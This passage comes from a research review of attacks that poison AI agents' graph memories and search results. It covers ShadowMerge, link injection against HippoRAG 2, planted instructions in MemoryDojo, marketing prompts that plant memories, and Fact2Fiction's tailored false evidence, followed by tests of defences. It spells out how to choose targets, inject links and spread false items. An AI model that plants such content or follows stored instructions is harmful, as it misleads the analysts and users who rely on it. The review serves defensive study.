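S_ext estimates how reliably software will extract the entity, and S_coll is lower if the entity's name could be confused with something else. σ is the share of likely future questions that would retrieve the entity or its neighbours. A server's network address would probably score well on all three. The attacker then picks a conflicting relation and searches for natural wording that works well with public substitutes for the extraction and retrieval software. Preparing one attack costs about half a US cent in model fees.

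Luo and colleagues tested agents that used Mem0, a popular memory framework, on medical questions, shopping recommendations and tasks with simulated tools such as banking and email. In each of 113 experiments, they stored 20 unrelated interactions, one genuine interaction about the target and one attack, then asked five related questions. GPT-5.5 extracted the relations and answered the questions.

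| Attack | Messages | Medical | Shopping | Tools | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claim | 1 | 35.0% | 44.1% | 7.6% | 28.9% |
| MINJA, an attack on text memories | 1 | 15.5% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 29.3% |
| GragPoison | 4 | 13.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| ShadowMerge | 1 | 94.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |

The team had to adapt MINJA and GragPoison to work through ordinary messages, which may have weakened those attacks. After ShadowMerge, 97.3% of answers to unrelated questions were still correct, compared with 98.4% without an attack, so users would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

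ShadowMerge's poisoned relation entered the right part of the graph in 95.8% of cases, and the software retrieved it in 94.8%. Almost every retrieval therefore led to the attacker's answer. The poisoned relation came first in the retrieved evidence 91.6% of the time. These figures cover only the poisoned relation, so they do not show how often the model also saw the genuine one and still chose the false value.

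The test conditions favoured the attacker. The agents were instructed to use relevant evidence from memory and not to invent outside facts, and they had no separate text memory. Each memory also held only one genuine interaction about the target. In a test on 30 targets, increasing the unrelated interactions from 20 to 40 left the attack's success rate at 90%, but the team did not test the effect of adding more evidence for the true answer. Three independent reports naming Group A, for example, might make a model less likely to give the false answer.

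Changing the model that answered the questions to DeepSeek-V4 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro did not weaken the attack. On ten of the simulated tool tasks, it succeeded 92% of the time with Mem0 and 80% with Graphiti, another graph memory. Graphiti stored the false relation every time but attached it to the right entity in only 80% of cases.

Luo and colleagues regard a user account as weaker access than the ability to add documents to an agent's collection. In OSINT the account is often harder to get, because anyone can publish a forum post but few outsiders have an account on a private intelligence system. ShadowMerge would suit an insider, or an attacker targeting a platform that accepts contributions from many organisations. A forum post might have the same effect if the agent wrote what it read into a shared memory, but the team did not test this.

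Checking the form of each relation would not stop the attack, because the false claim about S joins a valid group to a valid server with a permitted relation. Truta (2026) argues in *Structure Is Not Security*, the abstract of a November 2026 conference talk, that validating a graph's structure gives false assurance. The abstract contains no results.

### Attacks that use only authentic records

An attacker can also mislead an agent without showing it a false record. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies memories that several people or agents can write to. The attacker changes which of the other users' genuine records the agent reads. In one example, an agent has to send money to whichever of two authors was born first. The attacker adds six links that make a genuine but irrelevant passage rank first, and the agent pays the wrong author. Checking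 who wrote each record doesn't help, because everything the agent reads comes from a trusted writer.

The example uses HippoRAG 2, which ranks records with a method called Personalized PageRank. One can picture a reader who starts at the entities in the question, follows links at random, and returns to the start with probability α at each step. A record's score π is the share of time the reader spends there, and the agent receives the k records with the highest scores. If the attacker adds a link of weight W from a starting entity s to a chosen record w, the record's score rises by approximately

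κ = (1 − α) × π(s) × W / (W + str(s))

where str(s) is the total weight of the links that s already had. The record enters the selection if π(w) + κ is greater than the score of the last record selected. Suppose α is 0.5, π(s) is 0.6, the existing links have a total weight of 5 and the new link has a weight of 1. The gain is then 0.05, enough to lift a record from 0.02 to 0.07 and past one that scores 0.04.

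This calculation needs only the graph from before the attack, so an operator could use it to find vulnerable questions in advance. On a graph the team had not yet attacked, the predictions almost always ranked questions whose selection would change above the others. Adding six links changed the selection for up to half of the questions that HippoRAG 2 answered through its graph. The team added these links directly, which HippoRAG 2 does not let users do. However, they report that text processed by HippoRAG 2's own extraction software can also change the selection.

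Graphiti is vulnerable in a different way because it tracks when facts stop being true. With one contradictory statement, the attacker can make it mark another user's fact as expired. An agent that searched only current facts then got 64% of its previously correct answers wrong. In a different configuration, which ranks facts by how often people mention them, the attacker repeated a few of the victim's own true facts. This pushed other facts down the ranking and made 70% of 66 previously correct answers wrong. The model reading the records was Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model. A newer one might detect more often that the evidence did not answer the question.

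Group A could hide its link to S this way. If someone claimed the group had given up the server and the memory marked the genuine attribution as expired, the agent might report that nobody knows who controls the server.

### Stored instructions and stored facts

Graph memory offers some protection against planted instructions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems using GPT-5.6-Luna. The researchers added one malicious instruction to a tool result during an agent's first task, then gave the agent ordinary office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. The table gives the results for instructions that another model had improved through trial runs.

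| Memory system | Runs in which memory stored the instruction | Later tasks in which it was among the retrieved memories | Later tasks in which the agent followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 98% | 93% | 44% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 96% | 72% | 46% |
| Memora (linked facts and episodes) | 99% | 93% | 30% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 77% | 72% | 21% |
| Graphiti (graph) | 100% | 31% | 9% |

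Graphiti also had the lowest rate of followed instructions with three other models. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues examined, Graphiti had stored the entire instruction, but its searches returned facts about relations between entities, and none of these facts included the instruction.

A false fact does not have this disadvantage, because it can be stored as a relation, which is what Graphiti returns. That may be why ShadowMerge succeeded 80% of the time on the same system, although the two experiments used different tasks and models. An OSINT operator who chose a graph memory because it resisted planted instructions could still be exposed to false attributions.

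The attack succeeded less often when agents had longer histories, but it did not stop. When the agents began with about 48 harmless conversations in memory, those using Graphiti followed the instruction in only 1.5% of later tasks, but 13% of runs included at least one such task. With Memora, the figures were 5% of tasks and 45% of runs. The risk can therefore be substantial for an agent that works for months, even if the rate per task is low.

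The instruction also spread within memory, because agents stored new records after reading it. Of the tasks that retrieved the improved instruction, 63% with A-MEM and 37% with Graphiti retrieved at least one later copy of it. Deleting the original entry would leave those copies in place.

Other work describes attacks that would be harder to catch when the agent writes to memory. In one attack from *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the agent stores false facts because they seem relevant, without any instruction to remember them. In another, attackers repeat a claim so that the agent treats it as important when it condenses its memory. The benchmark *MemPoison* (2026) includes fragments that cause harm only in combination. For example, one post might say that S uses a certain hosting account, and another that Group B rents that account. Neither post names Group B as the operator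 of S, but an agent that retrieves both could draw that conclusion.

*MemVenom* (2026) places an entire malicious subgraph in a web agent's memory. Some nodes make the agent recall the subgraph when the agent sees a trigger, others hold the attacker's goal, and a third group gives that goal priority. The attacker can change the goal without rebuilding the rest of the subgraph.

### Memory poisoning outside the laboratory

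Companies have already tried to plant content in the memories of AI assistants for marketing. Microsoft (2026) found web pages with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links from email traffic. Website owners can create the buttons with a free software package.

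These figures count attempts, and Microsoft gives no figure for how many assistants stored the content or changed their recommendations. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. The method is closer to prompt injection than to planting a false fact, although some prompts included complete marketing copy for the assistant to remember.

The motive could easily extend to threat intelligence. One of the companies was a security vendor, and one prompt asked the assistant to remember a security vendor as an authority for research on a security topic. If an analyst's assistant stored that instruction, it might favour the vendor's account of who runs S over a competitor's better-supported account. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust the comments and forum posts on it, which anyone can write.

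None of these works documents a real attack on an OSINT system's knowledge graph. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because an altered property can look like a routine update, and an operator who keeps no log of database changes may be unable to detect it.

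## Experiments with agents that search among false sources

Unlike an agent that reads from a fixed graph, an agent that can search can look for a second source before it accepts a claim. In the following experiments, agents often didn't look for one, or looked and adopted the false claim anyway. Most of the experiments don't involve a knowledge graph, but the conclusions an agent reaches while searching are what it would later store in one.

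### How much damage one false page does

In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four artificial webs of 19 or 20 sites each, including news outlets, blogs, research pages and conspiracy sites. Their own software wrote the articles, so they knew which statements were true. They prepared 587 questions, leaving out any that a strong model could answer from memory. Each agent could search and open articles with almost no limit.

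In the test condition, the agent's first search returned an extra article as the top result. The article addressed the question directly and contained false details, such as invented statistics and studies. Each model answered every question ten times with the article and ten times without it.

| Model | Accuracy without the article | Accuracy with it | Tool calls without it | Tool calls with it |
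|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Two smaller models answered almost no questions correctly in either condition. They rarely searched, so their results don't show how false pages affect search agents. People who tried a small sample of the questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable.

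Shah and Ozgur had made 43% of the sites unreliable even in the comparison condition, which conflicts with their description of one false article among thousands of truthful sources. Their result shows the effect of adding another false article, written for the question and placed first. Accuracy counts all wrong answers alike, so it doesn't show how many came from that article.

Longer investigations are vulnerable too. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied deep-research agents, which search repeatedly, take notes and write a long report. They chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and generated documents that supported it. They tested two open-source agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent endorsed the false conclusion as its own in the report.

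Without planted documents, no report did so. With one, 54.7% did, averaged over the six combinations of program and model. The rate rose only slightly with two to five documents, to between 58% and 61%.

The 0% shows that the documents caused the agents to adopt the false conclusions, but not that the reports were otherwise accurate. The conclusions were too specific for an agent to reach by accident. One was that a chemistry program had a new function that improved accuracy by at least 17.3%, and that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it. Few web pages would contradict a claim about a function that doesn't exist, whereas reports that name Group A would contradict a claim that Group B controls server S.

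Zhu and colleagues also separated two steps that a single success rate hides:

adoption rate = share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a planted document × share of those tasks in which the report adopted its conclusion

Across the six combinations of agent and model, agents retrieved a planted document in 72% to 98% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 51% to 81% of those. WebThinker with Intern-S1-Pro, for example, retrieved a planted document in 72.0% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55.0% of all tasks.

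Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* shows how much retrieval matters. The company tested two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 641 difficult questions. When it inserted a false document into the search results, about 80% of answers matched the planted one. When it placed one false document per question in a collection of more than 100,000 clean ones, the larger model gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time. If the false documents it retrieved misled that model as often as in the first test, it must have retrieved one for about 29% of the questions.

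These are a vendor's own results, published in a blog post that also promotes its protection for agents and cites no fuller company paper. The 80% figure is more believable because it is close to the highest rates that Zhu and colleagues found after exposure.

### Position in the results and time of arrival

Shah and Ozgur suggest that models treat the top search result as the most reliable. Their experiment cannot test this because the false article was always at the top. Zhu and colleagues varied the position of the planted documents, and it made little difference. Adoption was 66.2% with the documents at the front of the results, 65.5% in their normal places and 64.5% at the back.

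Differences between the two set-ups may explain part of this. Shah and Ozgur's agents saw titles and short previews and had to choose which articles to open. Zhu and colleagues wrote previews that already stated or implied the false conclusion, and their searches each returned only about ten results. Rank could still matter on the open web, where an agent may never see a page far down the list.

A document's arrival time had a much larger effect. The table shows how often reports adopted the false conclusion, averaged over the three models.

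| When the documents appeared | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| After the last search, just before writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

These runs used up to three documents, so the 85.5% should be compared with the 40.5% for the first search, not with the 54.7% for a single document. WebThinker divides a task into narrow queries and compresses what it finds, so an early false document can drop out of its notes or be contradicted by other evidence, but neither can happen to a document that arrives after the last search.

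Salesforce inserted the false document at different points, from the first search to the fifth, and found that timing had almost no effect. The difference is probably due to the kind of task. Salesforce's questions had one short answer, and agents searched far less once they had found a page that seemed to contain it. Even a false document inserted early was therefore often among the last things an agent read. An agent writing a research report has to keep searching for information on other points.

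An attacker who can only publish pages doesn't control when an agent finds them. But many investigations could reasonably end with a search for recent news, and an agent that searched just before writing would see new false claims at the stage where Zhu and colleagues found agents most vulnerable.

### Publisher, format and wording

To test the effect of a source's reputation, Zhu and colleagues changed a document's supposed publisher while aiming to keep the quality of the writing constant. Reports adopted the document's conclusion in 61.0% of tasks when it seemed to come from a leading institution, 57.7% for a middling one and 46.2% for an obscure one. Format had a larger effect. The rate was 61.0% for academic papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts.

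Google's Gemini Deep Research responded more strongly to the publisher. It adopted the false conclusion 54% of the time when the publisher was a leading institution and 8% when it was an obscure one. Supplying one document instead of three lowered the rate from 54% to 27%. The team could not alter Gemini's web search, so they supplied the documents as local sources. These rates may not carry over to the open web, because a system might trust material from its user more than a page it found itself.

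The forum post about server S would have an unknown author and an informal format. The experiments changed only one of these features at a time, so the posts carried the names of leading institutions and the documents from obscure publishers looked like papers. Agents would probably adopt the claim less often from an anonymous post, but an attacker could publish it as a technical paper from an invented research laboratory.

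An attacker can also exploit the reputation of an established site by posting on it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies this method. According to Search Engine Land, the team ran the complete attack against STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of them open source. Checks of the finished reports missed the manipulation because the agents had worked the attacker's false recommendation into otherwise normal text.

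In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used POTEMKIN, software that sits between an agent and its tools and changes what the tools return. In one set of tests, five models judged 150 claims that fact-checkers had already assessed. The models gave wrong verdicts in 7.9% of clean runs, compared with 40.2% when one of ten retrieved passages was false, 55.8% when three were and 57.9% when five were. The rates for runs with false passages exclude cases in which the model declined to give a verdict.

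False passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the models most often, in 54.8% of cases. Formal text full of citations did so in 42.4%, and vague, informal text in 36.9%. Zhu and colleagues found the reverse for the first two styles, with academic writing more misleading than news writing. Their tasks called for research reports, while many of the fact-checked claims concerned public affairs, for which a news report is a natural source. The most persuasive style may be the one readers expect for the subject. In cyber threat intelligence, that could be the style of a security company's blog.

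Zhan and colleagues also compared pairs of claims that differed only in how confidently they were worded. Models wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims with cautious wording, such as "results suggest", and 6.8% of those with confident wording, such as "results prove". Error rates for false claims were similar, at 43.1% and 45.7%.

The paper presents the first result as a doubling of errors, but the percentages correspond to about 10 errors in 69 judgments and 5 in 73, a difference that chance could easily produce. If a larger test confirmed the result, it would be a problem for threat intelligence. Careful analysts often write that a group "probably" controls a server, and an agent might prefer a forger's unqualified claim.

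### Checking a claim in parts

Some fact-checking agents split a claim into smaller questions and search for each one separately. This should make them harder to fool, since a false document about the whole claim may not answer any of the smaller questions. In *Fact2Fiction*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two such agents, DEFAME and InFact, along with a simple system that searches for the whole claim. All three used GPT-4o-mini.

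The claims came from the benchmark Zhan and colleagues used, and each claim had its own collection of about 823 web items. The team kept only claims that the system judged correctly, then measured how often planted items reversed the verdict. Splitting reduced the success of PoisonedRAG, which writes false text about the whole claim, but it gave little protection against the team's own attack, Fact2Fiction.

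| System | PoisonedRAG, 1% false items | Fact2Fiction, 1% | PoisonedRAG, 8% false items | Fact2Fiction, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 42.4% | 43.4% | 57.4% | 65.7% |
| DEFAME | 33.5% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 35.8% | 46.0% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

Fact2Fiction first submits the claim and reads the system's explanation of its verdict. A language model then guesses the smaller questions and plans false answers that contradict the explanation. Questions that mattered more to the verdict receive more false items. If m is the number of items available and w_k is the weight of question k, that question receives

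m_k = ⌈m × w_k / (sum of all weights)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With eight items and weights of 5, 3 and 2, the questions would receive 4, 3 and 2 items. That makes nine, because rounding up can slightly exceed the budget.

With 1% false items, planted text made up about 65% of the evidence DEFAME retrieved under both attacks, so Fact2Fiction's advantage came from the content of its planted text. Most of the gain came from directing more items at the questions that mattered. Spreading the items evenly across questions lowered the success rate from 42.4% to 34.6%, while no longer tailoring the false answers to the explanation lowered it only to 40.9%.

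For server S, a published report that explains why analysts blame Group A would give an attacker much of the same information as the system's explanation.

Some of the reversed verdicts may not be due to the attack. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary, and the main comparison has no second clean run to show how often verdicts change without an attack. Planting mere restatements of a false claim, or denials of a true one, reversed 15% to 24% of verdicts at the 1% level, but an unknown share of those reversals could be ordinary variation.

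### Fake sources that refer to one another

An agent that follows references can also waste effort on invented sources. In another set of POTEMKIN tests, Zhan and colleagues added fake papers to a copy of a real citation network of 9,878 papers. The fake papers cited one another in circles of two, three or five. Agents had ten tool calls to review the literature on a topic.

Qwen2.5-72B opened at least one fake paper in 96.1% of runs, GPT-4o in 94.6%, DeepSeek-V3 in 74.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. Llama-3-70B had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it rarely followed references. It followed them properly in only 8 of 450 runs, and opened a fake paper in 7 of those. Once the other four models had opened a fake paper, they spent between 43% and 73% of their retrieval steps on fake papers.

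Only 0.9% of runs involved repeated visits to the same fake papers, by the paper's own count, although it describes agents caught in infinite loops. In 30.6% of runs the agent went around the loop once and then used up its remaining steps, and in 27.0% it trusted a fake paper without looping. The entry rate counts every run in which the agent opens a fake paper, even to check whether it is genuine.

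Resistance to false passages barely predicted resistance to fake references. A model trained on the results of one test predicted success in the other with a score of 0.55 or 0.58, where guessing would score 0.5. An OSINT agent that moves from a domain to a certificate to a social media profile might be misled in a similar way if an attacker had created all three. The links between them could also look like independent support, but these experiments didn't test that.

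### False write-ups about software flaws

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) most closely resembles the daily work of threat intelligence. Its agent investigates software flaws using 8,651 security write-ups of the kind people publish on blogs and in code repositories. The researchers spent 30 to 60 minutes writing each false write-up and tested whether a single one changed the agent's plan.

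The researchers used 11 security challenges, which are practice puzzles built around deliberate flaws, and 11 real vulnerabilities. In some tests they gave the agent the false write-up directly, and in others it had to find the text itself. They withheld correct write-ups where necessary, so the agent had little or no competing information. Under these conditions, all the models they compared adopted the false claim. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so on nine challenges each, and Claude did so on the five it attempted.

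Agents that accepted a false write-up sometimes dismissed a real flaw as harmless, pursued a method that could not work, or misunderstood how the flaw operated. A defender relying on such an agent might leave a vulnerable server unprotected.

Park and colleagues explain the results by what the agent could use to refute a claim.

| Evidence that could refute the claim | Their name for the claim | Outcome |
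|---|---|---|
| Source code or files in front of the agent | Code-verifiable | Rejected |
| Knowledge from the model's training | Knowledge-verifiable | Depends on the model |
| Behaviour of outside software that the agent doesn't observe | Runtime-dependent | Adopted |

The results for real vulnerabilities fit this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three well-documented ones, including Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. It accepted false claims about seven of the eight vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended. It used its knowledge of how the Redis database restricts scripts to reject the claim about the eighth, a flaw in Redis. An earlier model had accepted the same claim.

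The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers assigned real vulnerabilities to these classes partly according to whether the model accepted the claim. A stronger test would classify new claims first and then predict whether the model will accept them. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that attribution is especially vulnerable. An analyst's agent has no file that records who controls S, and a model's training cannot cover a server that appeared last week.

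### Telling the agent to check

Models can often recognise a falsehood when asked to look for it. Zhu and colleagues kept a planted document only if five models with search tools all judged it false. Three of the five were the models that ran the research agents, so these models rejected the documents in a direct check but adopted their conclusions during research.

The team tried two remedies on DeerFlow, where the models had adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of tasks. Instructing the models to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it lowered the range to 37–57%. When a second agent instead checked the finished report claim by claim, the range was 20–58%. With both remedies, it was 15–62%.

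For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination (62%) did slightly worse than either remedy alone (57% and 58%), though the difference could be due to chance. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

Park and colleagues had more success by telling their agent to separate claims it could verify from those it could not. Adoption dropped from 100% to zero or nearly zero on five challenges. Their agent could rely on the source code instead, which Zhu and colleagues' agents did not have. An agent asked about S could mark the claim about Group B as unverified, but that would not establish who controls the server.

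Caution can also make an agent less useful. In POTEMKIN, a prompt to scrutinise tool results reduced the success rate of false passages from 41% to 14%, but also reduced the completion rate for tasks with clean inputs from 83% to 54%. A filter for improbable text reduced attack success to 22% and completion to 48%. Zhu and colleagues counted only false conclusions, so their results do not show whether the instruction to verify also removed true ones.

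Removing retrieved items that were unusually similar to one another lowered Fact2Fiction's success rate at the 1% level from 42.4% to 26.0% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 26.6% on InFact. A perplexity filter would have caught little, because the attack's text was about as probable to a language model as genuine evidence.

### Do more searching, newer models or more true sources help?

More searching helps only if it leads the agent to better evidence. Shah and Ozgur's agents searched about as much with the false article as without it, and Salesforce's agents searched less. WebThinker seems to have benefited from searching further after an early false document. DEFAME and InFact also searched repeatedly, but Fact2Fiction gave them false evidence for each part of the claim.

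A rule that made an agent search again only when its confidence was low would often fail to trigger a needed search. In Shah and Ozgur's test, GPT-5's average gap between stated confidence and accuracy rose from 30 to 64 percentage points, and Salesforce's agents became more confident after reading false documents.

**Newer models** do better on some tests. Zhan and colleagues repeated part of their work with five later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When half the passages were false, the average share of wrong verdicts was 42.5%, down from 58.4%. Agents opened fake papers in 72.7% of runs, which Zhan and colleagues call essentially unchanged. That is true only without Llama-3, since the average for all five older models was 59.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the fewest wrong verdicts, at 26.3%, but still opened fake papers in 58% of runs.

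General ability was a poor predictor of adoption rate in Zhu and colleagues' study. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored highest of the three models on an index of general ability but had the highest adoption rate with WebThinker. In Shah and Ozgur's test, GPT-5 was the most accurate model in both conditions, but o3 kept a larger share of its original accuracy (35% against 28%).

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, more true sources protected the agent when they covered the same point as the false claim. Park and colleagues found that retrieving several documents substantially reduced adoption of false claims if correct documents existed, but did not help if none did. Shah and Ozgur's agents failed even with correct articles available, so having correct sources is not enough if the agent doesn't read them or gives them too little weight. The 100,000 clean documents in Salesforce's test mostly dealt with other questions,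 so they made the false document harder to find but did little to refute it.

### What a single planted document leaves out

The studies differ so much in design that nobody should rank agents by comparing their success rates.

| Study | Task | False material | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | Short factual answers | One article at the top of the first search | Same web without the article | GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% |
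| Zhu and colleagues | Research reports | One to five documents | No planted documents | Adoption rose from 0% to 54.7% with one |
| Zhan and colleagues | Verdicts on claims | One, three or five of ten passages | Clean passages | Wrong verdicts rose from 7.9% to between 40% and 58% |
| He and colleagues | Verdicts on claims, checked in parts | Items equal to 1–8% of the collection | Correct verdict before the attack | 42–64% of verdicts reversed |
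| Park and colleagues | Analysis of real vulnerabilities | One write-up per vulnerability | Three well-documented vulnerabilities | Opus 4.6 adopted 7 of 11 false claims |
| Salesforce | Hard factual questions | 641 documents among more than 100,000 | No planted documents | Larger model gave 22.9% planted answers |

Planting one document makes cause and effect clear, because the researcher knows what changed. It also fairly models an attacker with a single target. Some ordinary misinformation, however, is nearly right or out of date, and several sites may copy the same error. Accurate sources can also disagree because they describe different dates. Most of these tests measure whether an agent accepts one well-made lie, but an agent in this environment has to decide which of many imperfect sources to believe.

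An agent that rejected every new claim would also pass a test with a single planted falsehood, but it would be useless for finding new servers. Zhan and colleagues measured both errors on true claims and task completion with clean inputs, and He and colleagues included attacks on true claims. Most of the other headline results cover only whether the agent resisted the falsehood.

Shah and Ozgur's artificial webs come closest to a realistic mixture of reliable and unreliable sites. Their software lets researchers change the share of unreliable sites, but they kept it at 43%. Researchers could raise the share in steps from zero, without adding a tailored article, to measure how accuracy depends on it. One of the steps could be 9%, the disputed figure for OSINT tweets.

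### Errors that build up in a graph

None of these studies measures how errors accumulate in a knowledge graph over many rounds of collection. They score the answer to one task and do not carry its conclusions into the next. POTEMKIN includes a citation network, but its agents only read a frozen copy. The MemoryDojo experiments tracked copies of a planted instruction through an agent's later tasks, not false facts in an intelligence graph.

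A simple model shows what such a study would need to measure. Let F_t be the number of false facts in the graph after round t. Each round adds N new facts, of which a share e are false. Operators find and remove a share c of the existing false facts, and each existing false fact leads the agent to store b more on average, for example by steering its next searches. Then

F_{t+1} = (1 − c + b) × F_t + e × N

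If c is greater than b, the number of false facts settles at eN / (c − b). Suppose an agent adds 1,000 facts a week, 2% of them false, and operators remove 5% of the false ones each week. With no knock-on errors, the graph ends up with 400 false facts. If each false fact leads to 0.03 new ones a week, it ends up with 1,000. If each leads to 0.05 or more, the number keeps growing indefinitely.

The experiments in this section help estimate e when someone has planted false material. They do not estimate b or c, so they cannot show whether a graph that an agent maintains for a year would become more or less reliable.

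## Tests of defences

Removing write access from an agent's database connection closes the direct route into its knowledge graph, takes little effort and works with any model. No tested defence works as well against false text that the agent collects itself. Defences against such text assess the source, look for agreement between sources, or discard documents that disagree with the majority. An attacker who can publish enough plausible text can get around each of them, and few have been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked.

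### Recording where a fact came from

Three of the researchers who had generated fake threat reports with GPT-2 later worked on a defence. *Combating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence using Provenance in Cybersecurity Knowledge Graphs*, by Mitra, Piplai and colleagues, extends an existing vocabulary for security graphs to also cover the origin of each report. Their software gives every report an identifier and records its web address, publisher, author, country, date and type. The main types are blogs and after-action reports, which describe an attack after the fact. The software then links every extracted entity to the identifier of its source report.

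An analyst can use these links to limit a query to malware named in after-action reports. In the invented case, a query that excluded forum posts would return Group A as the controller of server S.

However, the links start from entities, not triples. Suppose an accurate company report describes how Group B once broke into S. The nodes for Group B and S would both link to that report as well as to the forum post, so anyone checking the false triple (Group B, controls, S) would find a reputable source that mentions both entities. Only provenance attached to the triple, as in TRACE-CTI, would show that the company report doesn't contain the claim.

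The software also extracts details such as the publisher and author from the collected text. An attacker could write a well-known company's name in that text, but the web address is harder to fake.

Mitra and colleagues add a provenance score. They count how often a publisher or author already occurs in the graph, convert the counts to weights with a softmax function, and average the weights. After-action reports have a preset weight of 0.7 and blogs 0.3. The counts measure a source's familiarity rather than its accuracy. Mitra and colleagues do not specify whether the function takes raw counts. If it does, then in a graph with only two publishers, one with five reports would have a weight of 0.95 and one with two reports a weight of 0.05. An attacker could raise a name's weight by publishing a series of harmless reports under it, then publish a false one.

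The team demonstrated the scheme on two reports by the security company Lookout. They planted no false reports and did not measure the accuracy of the extraction or the delay it adds, so the scheme's benefits and drawbacks are unknown.

Two related projects judge the content as well. *Cybersecurity Knowledge Graph Improvement with Graph Neural Networks* (Dasgupta, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) trains a model on triples known to be correct and uses it to score individual triples in a security graph. *KGV* (2024) assesses the credibility of threat reports by fact-checking them with a language model and a knowledge graph. Methods like these should catch claims that clash with what the graph already contains. But they may miss (Group B, controls, S), because it links a known gang to a known criminal server, as thousands of true triples do. A false fact already in the graph used for checking could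 also count against later reports that are correct.

### Scoring the source

Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018), in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, tried to predict which posts on Reddit's security forums were credible before a threat-intelligence system stored them. Graduate students specialising in cybersecurity labelled 2,000 random posts as credible or not, with three students judging each post. The team kept the 1,206 posts on which the students agreed well enough, of which 953 were credible. The 794 posts they dropped were probably the hardest to judge, and an operator would most want help with those.

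The system had two parts. One used features of the post and its author, such as the age and popularity of the account, the length of the post and the reputation of any website it linked to. The other turned the security terms in a post into vectors, added them up, and compared the sum with the centres of the credible and the non-credible posts. With d_c and d_i as the distances to those two centres, the reputation score is

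s = 1 − d_c / (d_c + d_i)

A post 2 units from the credible centre and 3 units from the other scores 0.6. Adding vectors discards word order, so "Group A attacked Group B" and "Group B attacked Group A" would receive the same score.

On a balanced set of 506 posts, classification was 58% accurate using only the features of post and author, 67% using only the vectors, and 71.5% using both. Guessing would have been right half the time, so an author's standing on the site was of little use by itself.

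The paper's table of errors does not show which class counts as positive. If it is "credible", the combined system accepted 69% of the credible posts and 26% of the non-credible ones. In the labelled sample, 21% of posts were non-credible. At those rates, applying the system to the sample would reduce the non-credible share to about 9% of accepted posts, but would also reject nearly a third of the credible posts.

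Khurana and colleagues did not test against an attacker who knew about the scoring. Such an attacker could buy an old account with a good record and link to a respected news site unrelated to the claim. The classifier also rated older posts as more credible, which is a drawback in threat intelligence because the first mention of a new server is always recent.

In *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) have several agents validate documents together and score credibility with a neural network that uses the links between them. They designed the system to tolerate some dishonest participants and report that it stays robust when participants hold different kinds of data. The forged post about S could still be a problem, since honest participants may all collect it.

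### Independent reports and copied ones

An operator can also wait until someone else reports the same thing. How much a report should count depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the report would appear if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. For independent reports, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios:

odds afterwards = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

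Suppose a claim has even odds of being true, and each of three reports is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If the second and third reports only copy the first, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. A system that mistakes the copies for independent reports would estimate a 1.5% chance that the claim is false, when the chance is 20%.

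Even a slight suspicion of copying matters. Assume that a report appears 40% of the time when a claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, which again gives a ratio of four. Assume also that there is one chance in ten that all three reports come from a single hidden source. The odds are then

(0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4³) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³) = 0.0976 / 0.0109 ≈ 9

so the claim has a probability of about 90%. A 10% doubt about independence has removed most of the benefit of having three reports.

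Some copies are easy to recognise. In the provenance scheme, the relation "was derived from" links a web address to the addresses it relies on, which exposes a copy that cites its source. A copy without a citation may repeat whole phrases, list the same server addresses in the same order, or contain a mistake that two people would be unlikely to make independently. Publication times help identify the original. But reports with different wording can still share a source. Two companies can each write their own report about the same scan of S, and software that compares only the text would count that scan twice.

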